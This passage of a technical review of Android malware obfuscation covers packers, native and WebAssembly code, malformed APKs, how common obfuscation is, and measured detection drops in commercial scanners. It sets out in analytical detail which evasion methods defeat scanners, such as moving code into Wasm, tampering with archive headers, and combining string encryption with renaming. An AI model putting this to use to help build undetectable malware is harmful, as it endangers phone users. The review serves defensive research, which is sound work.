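The loader leaves other traces. Duan and colleagues recognized commercial packers by the names of their activities and native libraries, which change little between versions. Asghari and Zhao (2025) agree in *To Unpack or Not to Unpack* that commercial packers usually don't try to hide their presence, but they found that identifying the specific packer is less reliable. APKiD, which Molina-Coronado and colleagues used to filter their dataset, treats "Jiagu" as the name of one packer, although it is a general Chinese term for app protection. A classifier may learn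 such traces instead of anything about the app itself, which bears on the false alarms discussed later.

### Stronger forms of packing

The simplest packers restore the whole DEX file at once, so an analyst who copies the memory at the right moment gets the original code. To prevent this, later packers expose less of the code at any one time or never restore the original bytecode.

| Form of packing | What happens when the app runs | What a static classifier can still read |
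|---|---|---|
| Whole DEX file encrypted | The loader restores the complete file in memory | Manifest, loader, names and sizes of files |
| Code restored piece by piece | The loader restores a method or group of methods when the app needs it | The same, and sometimes the names of classes and methods whose instructions are missing |
| Bytecode translated to native code | The processor runs machine code from a library | Manifest, declarations of native methods, the library file |
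| Bytecode translated for a private virtual machine | An interpreter supplied by the packer runs instructions in its own format | Manifest, the interpreter's library, a block of data in an unknown format |

For a static classifier, restoring code piece by piece is hardly worse than encrypting the whole file, because the instructions are unreadable in the APK either way, but the two methods differ in how hard it is to recover the code for further analysis. Duan and colleagues measured this difficulty by counting layers, where a new layer begins each time the app executes code that it has recently written to memory. Apps packed with apkprotect or Ali had one layer, those packed with Ijiami or Qihoo had four, Bangcle had nine and Tencent forty. In 2010 no packed sample had ten or more layers, but by 2015 almost a quarter did. Some malware authors wrote their own packers, and about 1.3% of the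 samples with custom packers had more than a thousand layers.

Translating a method to native code removes its Dalvik bytecode altogether. The DEX file declares that the method exists and that its body is in a library. Some packing services now translate an app's original code this way. Asghari and Zhao list conversion to C++ and virtualization among the advanced features that Chinese packing services offer, often in their paid plans. In 2018, Duan and colleagues reported that all the packers they studied avoided translating the app's original code because it was too difficult, and that Qihoo only precompiled some of the code it added itself.

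A packer that uses a private virtual machine converts the app's bytecode into a custom instruction set and includes an interpreter for it. The app's logic is still in the APK, but a classifier trained on Dalvik opcodes can't read it. If the packer changes the instruction set from one app to the next, a classifier can't learn it from earlier samples either. *Parema*, by Xue, Yan and colleagues, presents an unpacking framework specifically for these packers, but Asghari and Zhao describe its code coverage as partial.

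Asghari and Zhao point out that because protection depends on the plan, the same version of an app may exist in several packed variants, which differ by plan and app store. A classifier may therefore get different features from identical apps. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that testing only free versions is a limitation of their study, so paid protections may hide more than their results suggest.

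### Two studies of commercial packers

Duan and colleagues studied packing at scale with DroidUnpack, a tool that runs the full Android system in an emulator and monitors its memory from outside. It flags an app as packed when the app writes code to memory and then executes it, so it doesn't need a list of known packers and can detect custom ones that malware authors build themselves.

Researchers ran 93,910 malware samples from 2010 to 2015 in an emulator and found that 13,052 were packed. Custom packers accounted for 70.35% of these and Bangcle, the most popular commercial packer, for 16.64%. The researchers warn that the custom share may be too high, because they had signatures for only a few commercial packers. The total may be too low, since malware that detects the emulator can refuse to unpack.

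The choice of samples probably also lowers the total. Duan and colleagues included an app in their large dataset only if at least half of the products on VirusTotal flagged it. In a separate test, they submitted five recent malicious apps to commercial packing services, which refused one. Between 62% and 68% of the VirusTotal products detected each of the other four before packing, but only 27% to 39% did afterwards, so none of the packed versions would have qualified for the dataset. Four samples are too few to estimate an average drop, but they show that a collection selected this way can miss packed malware.

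Duan and colleagues wrote five small apps and compared their behavior before and after packing with six products: apkprotect, Ali, Bangcle, Ijiami, Qihoo and Tencent. They left out Baidu because it required a Chinese identity document.

To find out what packers add to an app, Dong and colleagues modified Android to record system calls, Java API calls and the creation of components. They ran each original app and its packed version through the same scripted actions for five minutes, and attributed whatever appeared only in the packed version to the packer. Their 196 packed apps came from 20 originals and covered seven services: Baidu, Bangcle, Ijiami, Qihoo, Naga, Manxi and Tencent. Some dated from 2017 and 2020, which let the researchers track changes over time.

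They found that packers added fewer unnecessary behaviors in later versions. Of the 2022 versions, only Baidu's still accessed sensitive data without the developer's knowledge. Because the features a packer adds can change between versions, a weight that a classifier learns from apps packed in 2017 might not suit apps packed by the same company five years later.

Packing also has drawbacks for an attacker. In tests by Dong and colleagues, it increased the time an app needed for its first start by up to 102%. The original apps passed compatibility tests on all supported Android versions, but many packed ones did not. Apps packed in 2017 by Baidu or Qihoo crashed on several versions, and one app packed by Baidu in 2022 could not be installed on any. These failures mostly affected packers older than the Android versions tested, but malware that doesn't start on a victim's phone is harmless there,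 even if a classifier misses it.

Both studies also tested whether the services screen the apps they pack. Dong and colleagues submitted 15 malicious apps from MalGenome, a malware collection that had been public since 2012. Baidu and Ijiami packed all 15, Bangcle packed 13, and Qihoo and Tencent refused them all. Screening evidently varies a lot, so the presence of a commercial packer is weak evidence that an app is safe. It is also weak evidence that an app is malicious, since the services exist for honest developers and, according to Dong and colleagues, some third-party app stores require packing.

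### Native libraries

Even an extractor that can disassemble native libraries has trouble finding the API features that most detectors use. In bytecode, the instruction that calls sendTextMessage() identifies the method. Native code calls Android's Java methods through the Java Native Interface (JNI), looking up the class and method by name, much as reflection does. If the app stores those names encrypted, they are unreadable in the library.

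When an app sends text messages from native code, a detector that reads only the manifest and the DEX file, such as Drebin, finds the permission to send them but not the call that does so. Graph-based detectors also miss connections between methods. Duan and colleagues explain that JNI breaks control-flow and data-flow analysis because part of each path lies outside the bytecode. A single chain can break several times, since a Java method can call a native function that calls another Java method.

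Some detectors read native code. RevealDroid counts the calls in it, and Android-COCO combines graphs of the bytecode and the native code, according to *AndroWasm* (Soi, Sanna and colleagues, 2026). This should help with malware that moves its logic into an ordinary native library. It helps much less with packed apps, because the commercial packers that Duan and colleagues examined used native libraries whose code and data sections stayed encrypted until after the app loaded them.

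A native library is not suspicious in itself. Asghari and Zhao note that many modern apps run mostly in native code for performance. Games are a typical example. The DEX file of such an app may reveal as little about the app's behavior as the DEX file of a packed app, even if the developer did not intend to hide anything.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly (Wasm) is a compact binary format for programs written in languages such as C, C++ and Rust. An Android app can run it in an embedded browser window, in a JavaScript engine or through a native library that contains a Wasm runtime. An extractor that reads only the manifest and the DEX file will miss a Wasm module stored in the APK's assets.

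Soi and colleagues tested whether malware could escape detection by moving code into a WebAssembly (Wasm) module. They took a simple ransomware app and a simple spyware app from a public repository and rebuilt both with a Wasm runtime. In the ransomware, they moved the whole routine that encrypts the victim's files into the module. In the spyware, they moved only the address that receives the stolen files and the call that triggers the upload. They scanned the original and modified versions with VirusTotal and MobSF, a widely used tool for analyzing mobile apps, and compared the results with those for versions obfuscated by Obfuscapk.

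| Version | Products that flagged the ransomware | Products that flagged the spyware |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 66 | 1 |
| Obfuscapk (average of class renaming, string encryption and reflection) | 14 | 14 |
| Wasm | 7 | 1 |

Detections of the ransomware dropped sharply, and MobSF also missed the encryption routine. The spyware result can't show such a drop, because only one product had flagged the original. MobSF still recognized that the modified spyware read files and sent data over the network, since the definitions of these API calls remained in the DEX file, but it no longer found the address. A Drebin-style classifier would probably lose one string feature from the spyware but most of the relevant code features from the ransomware.

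Obfuscapk gave an average of 14 detections for both apps, raising the number for one and halving it for the other. This suggests that some products reacted to the obfuscator rather than to what the apps do. Soi and colleagues say that Obfuscapk's techniques are well known and easy to identify. The comparison may therefore reflect which methods the products already recognize more than how well each method hides malicious code.

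The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of Wasm from that of moving code out of the DEX file. Soi and colleagues didn't test the same encryption routine in an ordinary native library, which might have produced a similar drop. The study used only two toy apps and no learned classifier from the research literature, so it is best seen as evidence of a blind spot in commercial scanners.

A Wasm module is easier to find than to understand. Soi and colleagues recommend searching an APK for Wasm files, for the Wasm signature inside data blocks, and for the libraries and API calls that run Wasm. A detector could use all of these as features. But if the app downloads the module after installation, the APK contains only the runtime and the code that loads the module, and benign apps may contain both.

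### Malformed APKs

A packed app is a valid file whose contents are hard to interpret, whereas a malformed APK breaks the file format's rules in a way that Android accepts but analysis tools don't. The app's code may be intact and unencrypted inside the APK, but the feature extractor stops with an error or returns only some of the features.

This happens because Android reads APKs less strictly than some analysis tools do. A ZIP archive such as an APK records each file's details twice, once directly before the file and once in an index near the end of the archive. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, explains that Android uses the index and substitutes a sensible value when an entry is invalid, while tools such as Apktool and Jadx check both places. If the two disagree, the app can still install but the tool may fail to open it. Other malformations affect the manifest, which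 Android stores in a binary format with its own internal sizes and offsets.

Unit 42 found almost 9,200 samples with tampered archive headers between June 2023 and June 2024, and lists the banking trojans BianLian, Cerberus and TeaBot among the families that use this method. In *Unpacking the Unpackable* (April 2026), the security company Cleafy reports malformations in over 3,000 Android malware samples, including TeaBot, TrickMo, Godfather and SpyNote. One malformation initially prevented Cleafy's analysts from classifying a sample that they later linked to TrickMo.

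Cleafy doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure of 3,000 or say how many of these samples install. A tampered file can easily be broken for Android as well, so the number of malformed files doesn't show how many working threats there are. Paganini's *Over 3,000 Android Malware spotted using unsupported/unknown compression methods to avoid detection* describes an earlier collection of similar size in which Android could load only 71 samples, though the two counts may not be comparable.

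The features a classifier loses depend on which file is unreadable. When Unit 42 tested one sample, 7-Zip, Apktool, Jadx, the Java archive tool, Unzip and Apksigner all failed to read the manifest, although Unzip extracted every other file without errors. An extractor that continues after such an error loses the manifest but keeps the code. The fraud app would therefore keep its API call and web address and score 1.7, just enough for the classifier to flag it. Packing hides the code instead, so if the developer also packed the app, the manifest and the code would both be missing and the score would be 0. These effects are inferred from how feature extraction works and have not been measured, because neither Unit 42 nor Cleafy tested a learned classifier.

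A score of 0 may mean only that the extractor found nothing, even though it looks like a confident benign verdict. The feature vector uses the same 0 for a feature that is absent and for one that the extractor couldn't check. A detector should record extraction failures separately and either return no verdict or send the app for another kind of analysis. Dropping unreadable apps from a research dataset causes a similar problem, because the published detection rates then leave out malware that a deployed detector would encounter.

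This failure can often be avoided by reading the archive as Android does or by repairing the file first. Unit 42 found that the open-source tool apkInspector extracted and decoded the manifest on which the other programs had failed. Cleafy's tool Malfixer, developed from an analysis of more than 70 samples, corrects the archive and the manifest and rebuilds the APK so that ordinary tools can open it. The detector should still take the certificate details and file properties from the original APK, because rebuilding changes the archive and invalidates the signature.

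A detector can also use the malformation as a feature. Hatching, which runs a malware analysis service, added signatures for malformed APKs to its sandbox. There is no reason for ordinary build tools to produce archives with contradictory headers, so such headers are probably a stronger warning sign than encryption or a native library. They would become a weaker sign if commercial packers used the same trick to protect legitimate apps.

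## How common are obfuscation and packing in benign apps and in malware?

Obfuscation is common in benign apps, though less so in the code developers write themselves. Wermke, Reaves and colleagues (2018), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Obfuscation Use in Google Play*, looked for renamed identifiers in 1,762,868 free apps. They found them in 64.51% of the apps, but in the developer's own main package in only 24.92%, which is the better measure of how often developers choose to obfuscate. Most of the difference comes from libraries, such as Google's advertising code, that are often already obfuscated when developers add them. A classifier that reads the whole DEX file also processes this library code, so the 64.51% figure describes its input.

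All large-scale figures on obfuscation and packing come from tools that detect them automatically, because researchers can't inspect a million apps by hand. Some of the published rates contradict each other, most likely because the tools make errors.

### Signatures and renamed identifiers

The simplest method is to search for traces that known tools leave behind. *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* examined apps packed by six commercial services and listed the files and classes that each one adds. Qihoo's packer, for example, adds a file called libjiagu.so and a class called com.qihoo.util.StubApplication. APKiD also searches for known traces. A signature search is fast, but a packing service can change its traces with an update, and the search misses any tool that isn't on the list. Missed tools matter most for malware, whose authors often build their own packers.

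Renaming can be detected from the pattern of the new names. ProGuard, the free obfuscator that Android's build tools used before R8, assigns names in alphabetical order, from a to z, then A to Z, then aa, ab and so on. Wermke and colleagues wrote a tool, Obfuscan, that generates the names ProGuard would have chosen and compares them with the names in the app. They compiled 100 open-source apps with and without ProGuard, and Obfuscan found renamed classes in 98 of the obfuscated versions and none of the others. It was less reliable for field names, wrongly flagging 8 of the 100 unobfuscated versions, because programmers often choose short field names themselves. Obfuscan doesn't detect string encryption or packers.

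The detector in *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* counts how often each sequence of three characters occurs in an app's names. These frequencies differ between meaningful and random names, and a classifier learns to tell the two apart. In testing, it missed 0.6% of the obfuscated apps and flagged no unobfuscated ones. It also recognized all 200 apps processed with Allatori, a commercial obfuscator not used in training. The researchers removed more than 12,000 known libraries before the analysis, but an unlisted library can still make an app look obfuscated.

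### Tracing reflective calls

Reflection is easy to find because the same few calls usually occur in the same order. It is harder to tell whether an app uses reflection to hide something, because benign apps also use it to reach Android functions that are not officially public or to check whether a class exists before using it.

*Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* traced each reflective call backwards through the code to find the text that supplied the class and method names. This recovered the target in 65.7% of cases for Google Play apps, 50.2% for apps from Chinese markets and 27.1% for malware. The tool didn't follow values into other functions, so it failed whenever another function supplied the name. In malware, that was mostly a decryption function.

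The targets they recovered also differed. The most frequent in the Google Play apps was a method that lets parts of an app exchange messages, typically called inside a check that its class exists. In malware, the two most frequent were String.valueOf, a basic text function that needs no reflection, and SmsManager.getDefault, which gives an app access to text messaging. Detectors that only count reflective calls miss this difference.

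### AndrODet and the family problem

String encryption is harder to detect than renaming, and a detector's high accuracy can be misleading, as it was for AndrODet (Mirzaei et al., 2019). AndrODet detects renaming, string encryption and control-flow obfuscation. For string encryption, it computes eight averages over all the text in an app, including length, the number of certain symbols and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the characters are. Its developers reported an accuracy of over 80%.

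Mohammadinodooshan, Kargén and Shahmehri (2019), in *Comment on "AndrODet: An Adaptive Android Obfuscation Detector"*, found a flaw in AndrODet's evaluation. Most of the data came from AMD, a collection of 24,553 malware samples from 71 families. In most families either every sample encrypts its strings or none does, and only 3,883 samples belong to families that contain both kinds. A classifier that recognizes the families can therefore give the right answer without having learned anything about encryption.

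They repeated the training on 100 random halves of the collection and tested on the other halves. Accuracy averaged 92% for a classifier trained on all its data at once and 89% for one trained on a stream of samples. On 100 new splits in which no family appeared in both the training and test sets, accuracy fell to 50% and 51%, respectively. Because a third of the samples belonged to one family, they also left out each family in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. The weighted accuracy was 51% and 59%, and the F-scores were only 0.14 and 0.23.

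AndrODet also did well on a second collection, PraGuard, but this is weak evidence that it generalizes. PraGuard's creators used DexGuard, which stores encrypted text as arrays of bytes, while most other obfuscators leave it in the strings that held the plain text. Mohammadinodooshan and colleagues found that 90% of the encrypted samples had no ordinary text left. A one-line rule that flags apps with an average text length of zero would detect these samples as well as a trained model.

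They blamed the features more than the learning method. Encrypting only a few of an app's strings hardly changes an average over all of them, so they suggested judging each string separately. They didn't test AndrODet's detection of renaming or control-flow changes.

The critique is a reason to treat other detectors of string encryption with caution. The one in *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* was right for 98.5% of 200 test apps, but its encrypted examples came from only two tools, DashO and DexProtector, and the paper describes no test on a third. Malware that uses its own encryption routine may look quite different from those examples.

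### Asking a language model

A large language model, trained on a lot of text and code, can judge whether code is obfuscated without any training on examples of obfuscation. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps*, from June 2026, tested six such models. The researchers converted each app's bytecode to readable instructions, removed known libraries and drew a random sample of the remaining classes. They asked each model five times whether each class was obfuscated and took the majority answer. They counted an app as obfuscated if the share of sampled classes judged obfuscated exceeded a threshold.

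Their benchmark started from ten open-source apps, which they obfuscated with nine Obfuscapk techniques and, separately, with R8. The best combination of model, prompt and threshold was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a prompt that listed common techniques, and a threshold of 10%. It found every obfuscated app and flagged none of the ten clean ones. But the researchers selected it from 162 combinations using the same apps, and raising the threshold to 20% lowered the difference between the true and false positive rates from 1.00 to 0.73. The perfect score is therefore probably due in part to that selection.

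In a second test, the researchers gave the models a list of techniques and asked which one a class used. The table shows how often GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b, the best downloadable model tested, answered correctly.

| Technique | GPT-5 mini, first answer | GPT-5 mini, among first three | gpt-oss-20b, first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class renaming | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| String encryption | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
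| Redundant jumps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Branches never taken | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Field renaming | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Method renaming | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Junk overloaded methods | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Call indirection | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Reflection | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| **Overall** | **0.84** | **0.94** | **0.73** |

With about ten apps per technique, one app changes a score by about 0.1, so only large differences are meaningful. Reflection was by far the hardest technique for GPT-5 mini, probably because it alters only a few instructions in a class and benign code contains the same calls. The benchmark has no packed apps. The method took almost five minutes per app and can't detect obfuscation in native code or JavaScript. The researchers left out stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.8 because of the cost, so newer systems may do better.

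### Google Play from 2016 to 2026

*An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2025) provides the longest series of measurements. The researchers analyzed 548,967 apps from two large downloads of the store, made around 2018 and in 2023, and dated each app by its last update. Their classifier, which uses 37 features such as the percentage of class names with only one letter, labeled 56.25% of the apps as obfuscated. The share was between 50% and 55% from 2016 to 2018 and reached about 66% in 2023. The researchers left 2019 and 2020 out of most of their analysis because few apps in either download were last updated in those years, and many of these were probably abandoned.

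Obfuscation was already common among the thousand top-ranked apps, at 93.4% in the first download and 92.5% in the second. Among apps ranked below the top 30,000, it rose from 53.4% to 61.9%, so nearly all of the growth came from less popular apps. One likely cause is R8, which made renaming easier to turn on from April 2019.

Wermke and colleagues also found that popular apps were obfuscated more often when they counted only the developer's own code. The share of obfuscated apps was between 24% and 28% for apps with fewer than a million downloads, and 50% for the 160 apps with more than 100 million. Some developers try to obfuscate their apps but fail. In an experiment with 70 Android developers, 78% could not configure ProGuard correctly for a realistic app, and 38% wrongly believed they had succeeded.

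The overall trend in Niroshan and colleagues' data is more believable than their figures for particular tools. They attributed 40.92% of the obfuscated apps to ProGuard, 36.64% to Allatori, 1.01% to DashO and the rest to unknown tools. Allatori is commercial, and Wermke and colleagues listed its price as $290. Of the 148 developers who told Wermke's team which tools they had used, 127 named ProGuard and at most one named Allatori. Even if the survey missed some professional users, that result is hard to reconcile with Allatori accounting for more than a third of the obfuscated apps.

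Their figures for techniques have a similar problem. They found control-flow changes in 81.04% of the obfuscated apps, although they describe ProGuard as a tool that only renames and optimizes. At least 22% of the obfuscated apps must therefore have counted both as ProGuard apps and as apps with altered control flow. Libraries obfuscated with another tool could explain part of this overlap, since the classifier judges the whole APK, but classification errors probably contribute too. They also found string encryption in 62.76% of the obfuscated apps, which is about 35% of all the apps they analyzed. *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* reports that almost no benign apps used it in 2016 and 2017. The lower figure is more plausible for that period, because ProGuard, the free default tool, can't encrypt strings.

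A later retest casts doubt on the classifier. On the benchmark in *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps*, it found 78% of the obfuscated apps but also flagged nine of the ten clean ones. In the original study, it flagged none of 17 clean Google Play apps that the researchers had labeled by hand. The retest's researchers point out that the original training data included apps made with a demo version of Allatori, which writes the tool's name into the code. This could explain why obfuscated apps were easy to recognize in the original test, but not why clean apps later looked obfuscated. That may be due to a shortage of clean training examples, since only 75 of the 349 apps used for training and testing were clean.

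However, the error rates from the retest can't hold for Google Play as a whole. A classifier that flags 78% of obfuscated apps and 90% of unobfuscated ones would flag between 78% and 90% of any mixture of the two, but this one flagged 56%. The retest shows that the classifier can fail badly on some apps, but it doesn't refute the overall figure.

The newest estimate comes from the same 2026 evaluation, in which GPT-5 mini judged 72% of 1,000 random Google Play apps to be obfuscated, using the threshold chosen on the benchmark. A threshold of 50% would have lowered the share to 51%. Two of the researchers then inspected 44 flagged and 44 unflagged apps by hand, without seeing the model's answers. They found that 82% of the flagged apps were obfuscated, and that the model had missed very few others. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate from 72% to about 60%, with a margin of roughly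 ten points. The researchers suggest that obfuscation may have increased since 2023, but the corrected figure doesn't support that.

### Chinese app markets and malware

Only one of these studies, *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques*, reports rates for both benign apps and malware using the same detectors. It covers 114,560 apps collected in 2016 and 2017. The benign apps came from Google Play and six Chinese markets, and the malware came from VirusShare and VirusTotal.

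| | Google Play | Chinese markets | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 26,614 | 65,666 | 22,280 |
| Renaming | 43.0% | 73.0% | 63.5% |
| String encryption | Almost none | Almost none | More common |
| Any use of reflection | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Reflective calls with a readable target | 65.7% | 50.2% | 27.1% |
| Commercial packing | Lowest | Higher | Higher |

Renaming was about one and a half times as common in malware as in Google Play apps, but less common in malware than in apps from the Chinese markets. A classifier would therefore learn to treat renaming as a sign of malware or of a benign app depending on which market's apps it was trained on. The researchers attribute the difference between the markets to piracy. Nearly 20% of apps in the Chinese markets were repackaged or cloned, which gave developers there more reason to protect their code.

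More than a third of the malware samples did not use identifier renaming. The researchers inspected some of these samples and concluded that some malware authors were beginners. Other samples had a harmless main part and a suspicious library, often for advertising, that antivirus products had flagged. These may not have been malware, so mislabeled apps can distort the measured rates of obfuscation in malware.

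The way an app renames its code may distinguish malware from benign apps better than whether it renames code at all. Benign apps mostly kept the default names, such as a, b and aa, whereas malware more often used unusual accented letters or strings of look-alike characters, such as capital I and lowercase l. About 17.6% of the malware with encrypted strings contained several decryption routines and switched between them.

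String encryption separated malware from benign apps more clearly than renaming did, though this result depends on the less well tested of the two detectors. Kargén, Mauthe and Shahmehri (2023), in *Characterizing the Use of Code Obfuscation in Malicious and Benign Android Apps*, compared over 200,000 malicious apps with 13,436 from Google Play and found that reflection-based obfuscation was much more common in the malware. This is consistent with the earlier result that the two groups used reflection about equally often, since most benign uses of reflection don't hide anything.

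Packing varies more with the market than with the type of app. Wermke and colleagues found the Bangcle packer in only 207 of their 1.76 million Google Play apps, or 0.01%, although they did not search for packers systematically. Packing was more common in the app markets of China, where many packing services are based. Whether an app is packed is therefore a clue to where it comes from, and a dataset whose benign apps all come from Google Play would make packing look much more suspicious than it is in China.

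Duan and colleagues found that 13.9% of the malware in their 2010 to 2015 collection was packed. That figure is more than ten years old and probably too low even for its period because of how they selected the samples. The malware from VirusShare and VirusTotal may have the same bias, since packed malware that scanners miss is less likely to enter such a collection with a malicious label.

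## How far does obfuscation lower detection by commercial anti-malware products?

Commercial anti-malware products miss much more malware after obfuscation, but this is only indirect evidence about learned classifiers. The products combine signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, with hand-written rules and learned models. Maiorca, Ariu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stealth Attacks* that most products are closed, so outsiders don't know exactly how they detect malware. A signature can be as simple as a file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing one byte of the file defeats such a signature but would hardly affect a classifier that adds up the weights of hundreds of features.

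Measured detection rates also depend on how researchers run the products. Preda and Maggi (2017) explain in *Testing Android Malware Detectors Against Code Obfuscation* that an anti-malware app on a phone has no more privileges than any other app, so it mostly scans files. VirusTotal is more convenient for large tests, but it runs command-line versions of desktop products with their mobile signatures. VirusTotal itself advises against using it to compare products. Some anti-malware apps also detect certain malware only during installation, which a file scan can't reproduce.

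### Tests from 2011 to 2014

In *ADAM* (2012), Zheng, Lee and Lui presented a tool that produced 1,484 variants of 222 malware samples, applying one transformation per variant. They scanned the variants with ten products on VirusTotal and one installed locally. According to Preda and Maggi, the average detection rate fell from 93.8% to 82.3% with the most effective kind of repackaging, and to 51.0% with the most effective code change.

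In *Catch Me if You Can*, Rastogi, Chen and Jiang used their tool DroidChameleon to test ten popular anti-malware products. Combining at most two transformations was enough to defeat detection, but they started from only six malware samples.

Maiorca and colleagues obfuscated about 1,500 samples with DexGuard and tested them against 13 products on real phones, using signatures from February 2014. The median detection rate stayed close to 100% after renaming alone and was about 90% after reflection alone. Renaming and string encryption together lowered detection much more. When the researchers also added reflection and class encryption, which works much like packing, no product detected more than about 35% of the samples. Class encryption also nearly tripled the size of the apps.

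Some of the remaining detections occurred because several products recognized individual files in the assets folder as malicious. After the researchers encrypted these files too, detection fell to zero for every product except Trend Micro's.

Maiorca and colleagues also repeated the DroidChameleon test on the same six samples with five of the products. In 28 of the 30 product-sample pairs, the least invasive change that avoided detection differed from the one that had worked in 2013, and was usually more invasive. The products had evidently improved on these samples, although vendors had had an extra year to study them.

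Another experiment by Maiorca and colleagues shows how much the products relied on strings. They wrote one harmless app and made a version of it for each malware sample, containing all of that sample's strings but never using them. Half of the products flagged at least 80% of these versions, typically under the name of the malware that had supplied the strings. Products that analyzed the bytecode did not make this mistake. A classifier trained on string features could be fooled in the same way, but one that also uses API calls and permissions would have evidence that the app is harmless.

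Preda and Maggi applied their tool AAMO to 1,260 samples and tested six free anti-malware phone apps on them, with signatures from January 2014. They added groups of changes cumulatively, so each figure in the table includes the effect of all earlier groups.

| Changes applied so far | Average of six products | Avast | Dr. Web | Zoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
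| Repackaging, reassembly and realignment | 78.8% | 98.2% | 85.8% | 20.0% |
| Simple control-flow changes | 77.6% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 20.0% |
| Reflection, call indirection and reordering | 65.1% | 96.5% | 33.5% | 20.0% |
| Renaming in the code | 39.3% | 60.3% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Renaming of resources | 21.1% | 10.3% | 33.1% | 0% |
| Encryption | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The products had very different weaknesses, which the average does not show. Zoner lost most of its detections when the APK was only taken apart and put back together, so it probably relied on exact file contents. Avast tolerated every change to the code's structure but depended on names, while Dr. Web showed the opposite pattern. The zeros in the last row are less certain to matter to real attackers, because Preda and Maggi checked by hand that apps kept their behavior for only a subset of the samples.

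### The largest test

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on the Effects of Code Obfuscations*, Hammad, Garcia and Malek (2018) collected 3,000 malicious apps from several public collections and 3,000 benign apps from Google Play that no VirusTotal product had flagged. They used seven tools to apply 29 obfuscation strategies, producing 73,362 obfuscated apps. Four of the strategies leave the bytecode's instructions essentially unchanged, seven change them, and 18 are combinations. They scanned all the apps on VirusTotal with 61 products and reported in detail on the 21 most popular.

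The average F-score of the 21 products fell from 87% on the original apps to 67% on the obfuscated ones. Hammad and colleagues call the F-score a "detection rate", but it also counts false alarms. AegisLab's score, the highest on the originals, fell from 96% to 55%. AegisLab misclassified 247 of the 6,000 original apps and 27,636 of the obfuscated ones.

| Strategy | Average F-score |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
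| New signature only | 85% |
| Realignment of files in the archive | 83% |
| Reordering of methods and variables | 76% |
| Disassembly and reassembly | 72% |
| Control-flow changes | 68% |
| Renaming of methods and variables | 67% |
| Junk code | 66% |
| Reflection | 64% |
| String encryption | 63% |
| Renaming of classes and packages | 61% |
| Manifest changes | 60% |
| String encryption and renaming | 42% |
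| String encryption, renaming and control-flow changes | 41% |

The manifest changes only added permissions or intent filters, but they lowered detection more than any other single strategy. McAfee's detection rate fell from 94% to 21%. The drop is easy to explain if the product compares the manifest with a stored copy or its hash, as Maiorca and colleagues believed some products did, but hard to explain if it weighs the permissions an app requests, because the original permissions are still there. A Drebin-style classifier would still receive all the original manifest features, and the additions would lower the app's malware score only if they had negative weights. The result therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to such classifiers without a separate test.

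Reflection lowered detection rates for some products and raised them for others. Trustlook's rate fell from 84% to 0% and Dr. Web's from 87% to 40%, while those of F-Secure, GData, BitDefender and Emsisoft rose. Hammad and colleagues concluded that heavy use of reflection made apps look suspicious. AVG caught nearly all the malware that used it, but also flagged 307 benign apps. The researchers therefore advise honest developers to avoid reflection.

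### What the F-score hides

The F-score introduced earlier is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of detected malware samples, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed malware samples. False alarms and missed samples count equally in the formula, so a lower score doesn't show which of them increased.

If a product raises no false alarms, its score depends only on the share of malware it detects. A score of 87% then means it detects about 77% of the malware, and a score of 67% means it detects about half. The 77% figure is probably about right for the original apps, because no product had already flagged the benign ones. The estimate of half is less certain because obfuscation can cause false alarms.

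AVG's F-score fell only from 94% on the original apps to 88% on those obfuscated with reflection, but it flagged an estimated 85% of the benign apps in the second group. Hammad and colleagues don't report how many of that group's 1,487 apps were benign, so the estimate is worked out from the score. An F-score of 88% with 307 false alarms and almost no missed malware implies roughly 1,130 malicious and 360 benign apps. Because the published score is rounded, the share of benign apps flagged could be anywhere from about three quarters to nearly all. Flagging every app in the group would have given an F-score of about 86%, only two points lower than AVG's.

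The score also depends on the share of apps that are malicious, which differed because the obfuscation tools failed on different numbers of benign and malicious apps. About 60% of the apps that ProGuard processed successfully were malicious, compared with about 79% for DashO. A program that flagged every app would score 75% on ProGuard's apps and 88% on DashO's. If the products had the same error rates on both sets, they should have scored higher on DashO's apps, but they averaged 51% on those and 62% on ProGuard's. The difference in the share of malicious apps can't explain the low score on DashO's apps and may even have raised it.

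### Did the obfuscated apps still work?

To check whether the obfuscated apps still ran, Hammad and colleagues chose 250 original apps and took one obfuscated version of each from every tool. They installed the versions on a phone, then sent the same 1,000 random events to each working installation and its original. They compared which components ran and which errors occurred, first ignoring order and then requiring it to match.

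| Tool | Average F-score | Installed, of 250 | Same components and errors | Also in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarsigner (new signature only) | 85% | 249 | 248 | 150 |
| ADAM | 83% | 84 | 67 | 46 |
| Allatori | 73% | 213 | 188 | 122 |
| Apktool (disassembly and reassembly) | 72% | 249 | 246 | 154 |
| DroidChameleon | 63% | 249 | 83 | 31 |
| ProGuard | 62% | 248 | 237 | 131 |
| DashO | 51% | 49 | 0 | 0 |

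The last column makes the tools look worse than they are. Re-signing doesn't change an app's code, but only 150 of 249 re-signed apps ran their components in the original order. The test itself probably caused most of these differences, so the column that ignores order is more reliable.

DashO avoided detection most often, but only 49 of its 250 apps installed, and none of those ran correctly. The two lowest scores in the strategy table, 42% and 41%, probably also describe apps that didn't work. Those scores are for apps with string encryption and renaming, with or without control-flow changes, and judging by the app counts, all of those apps came from DashO.

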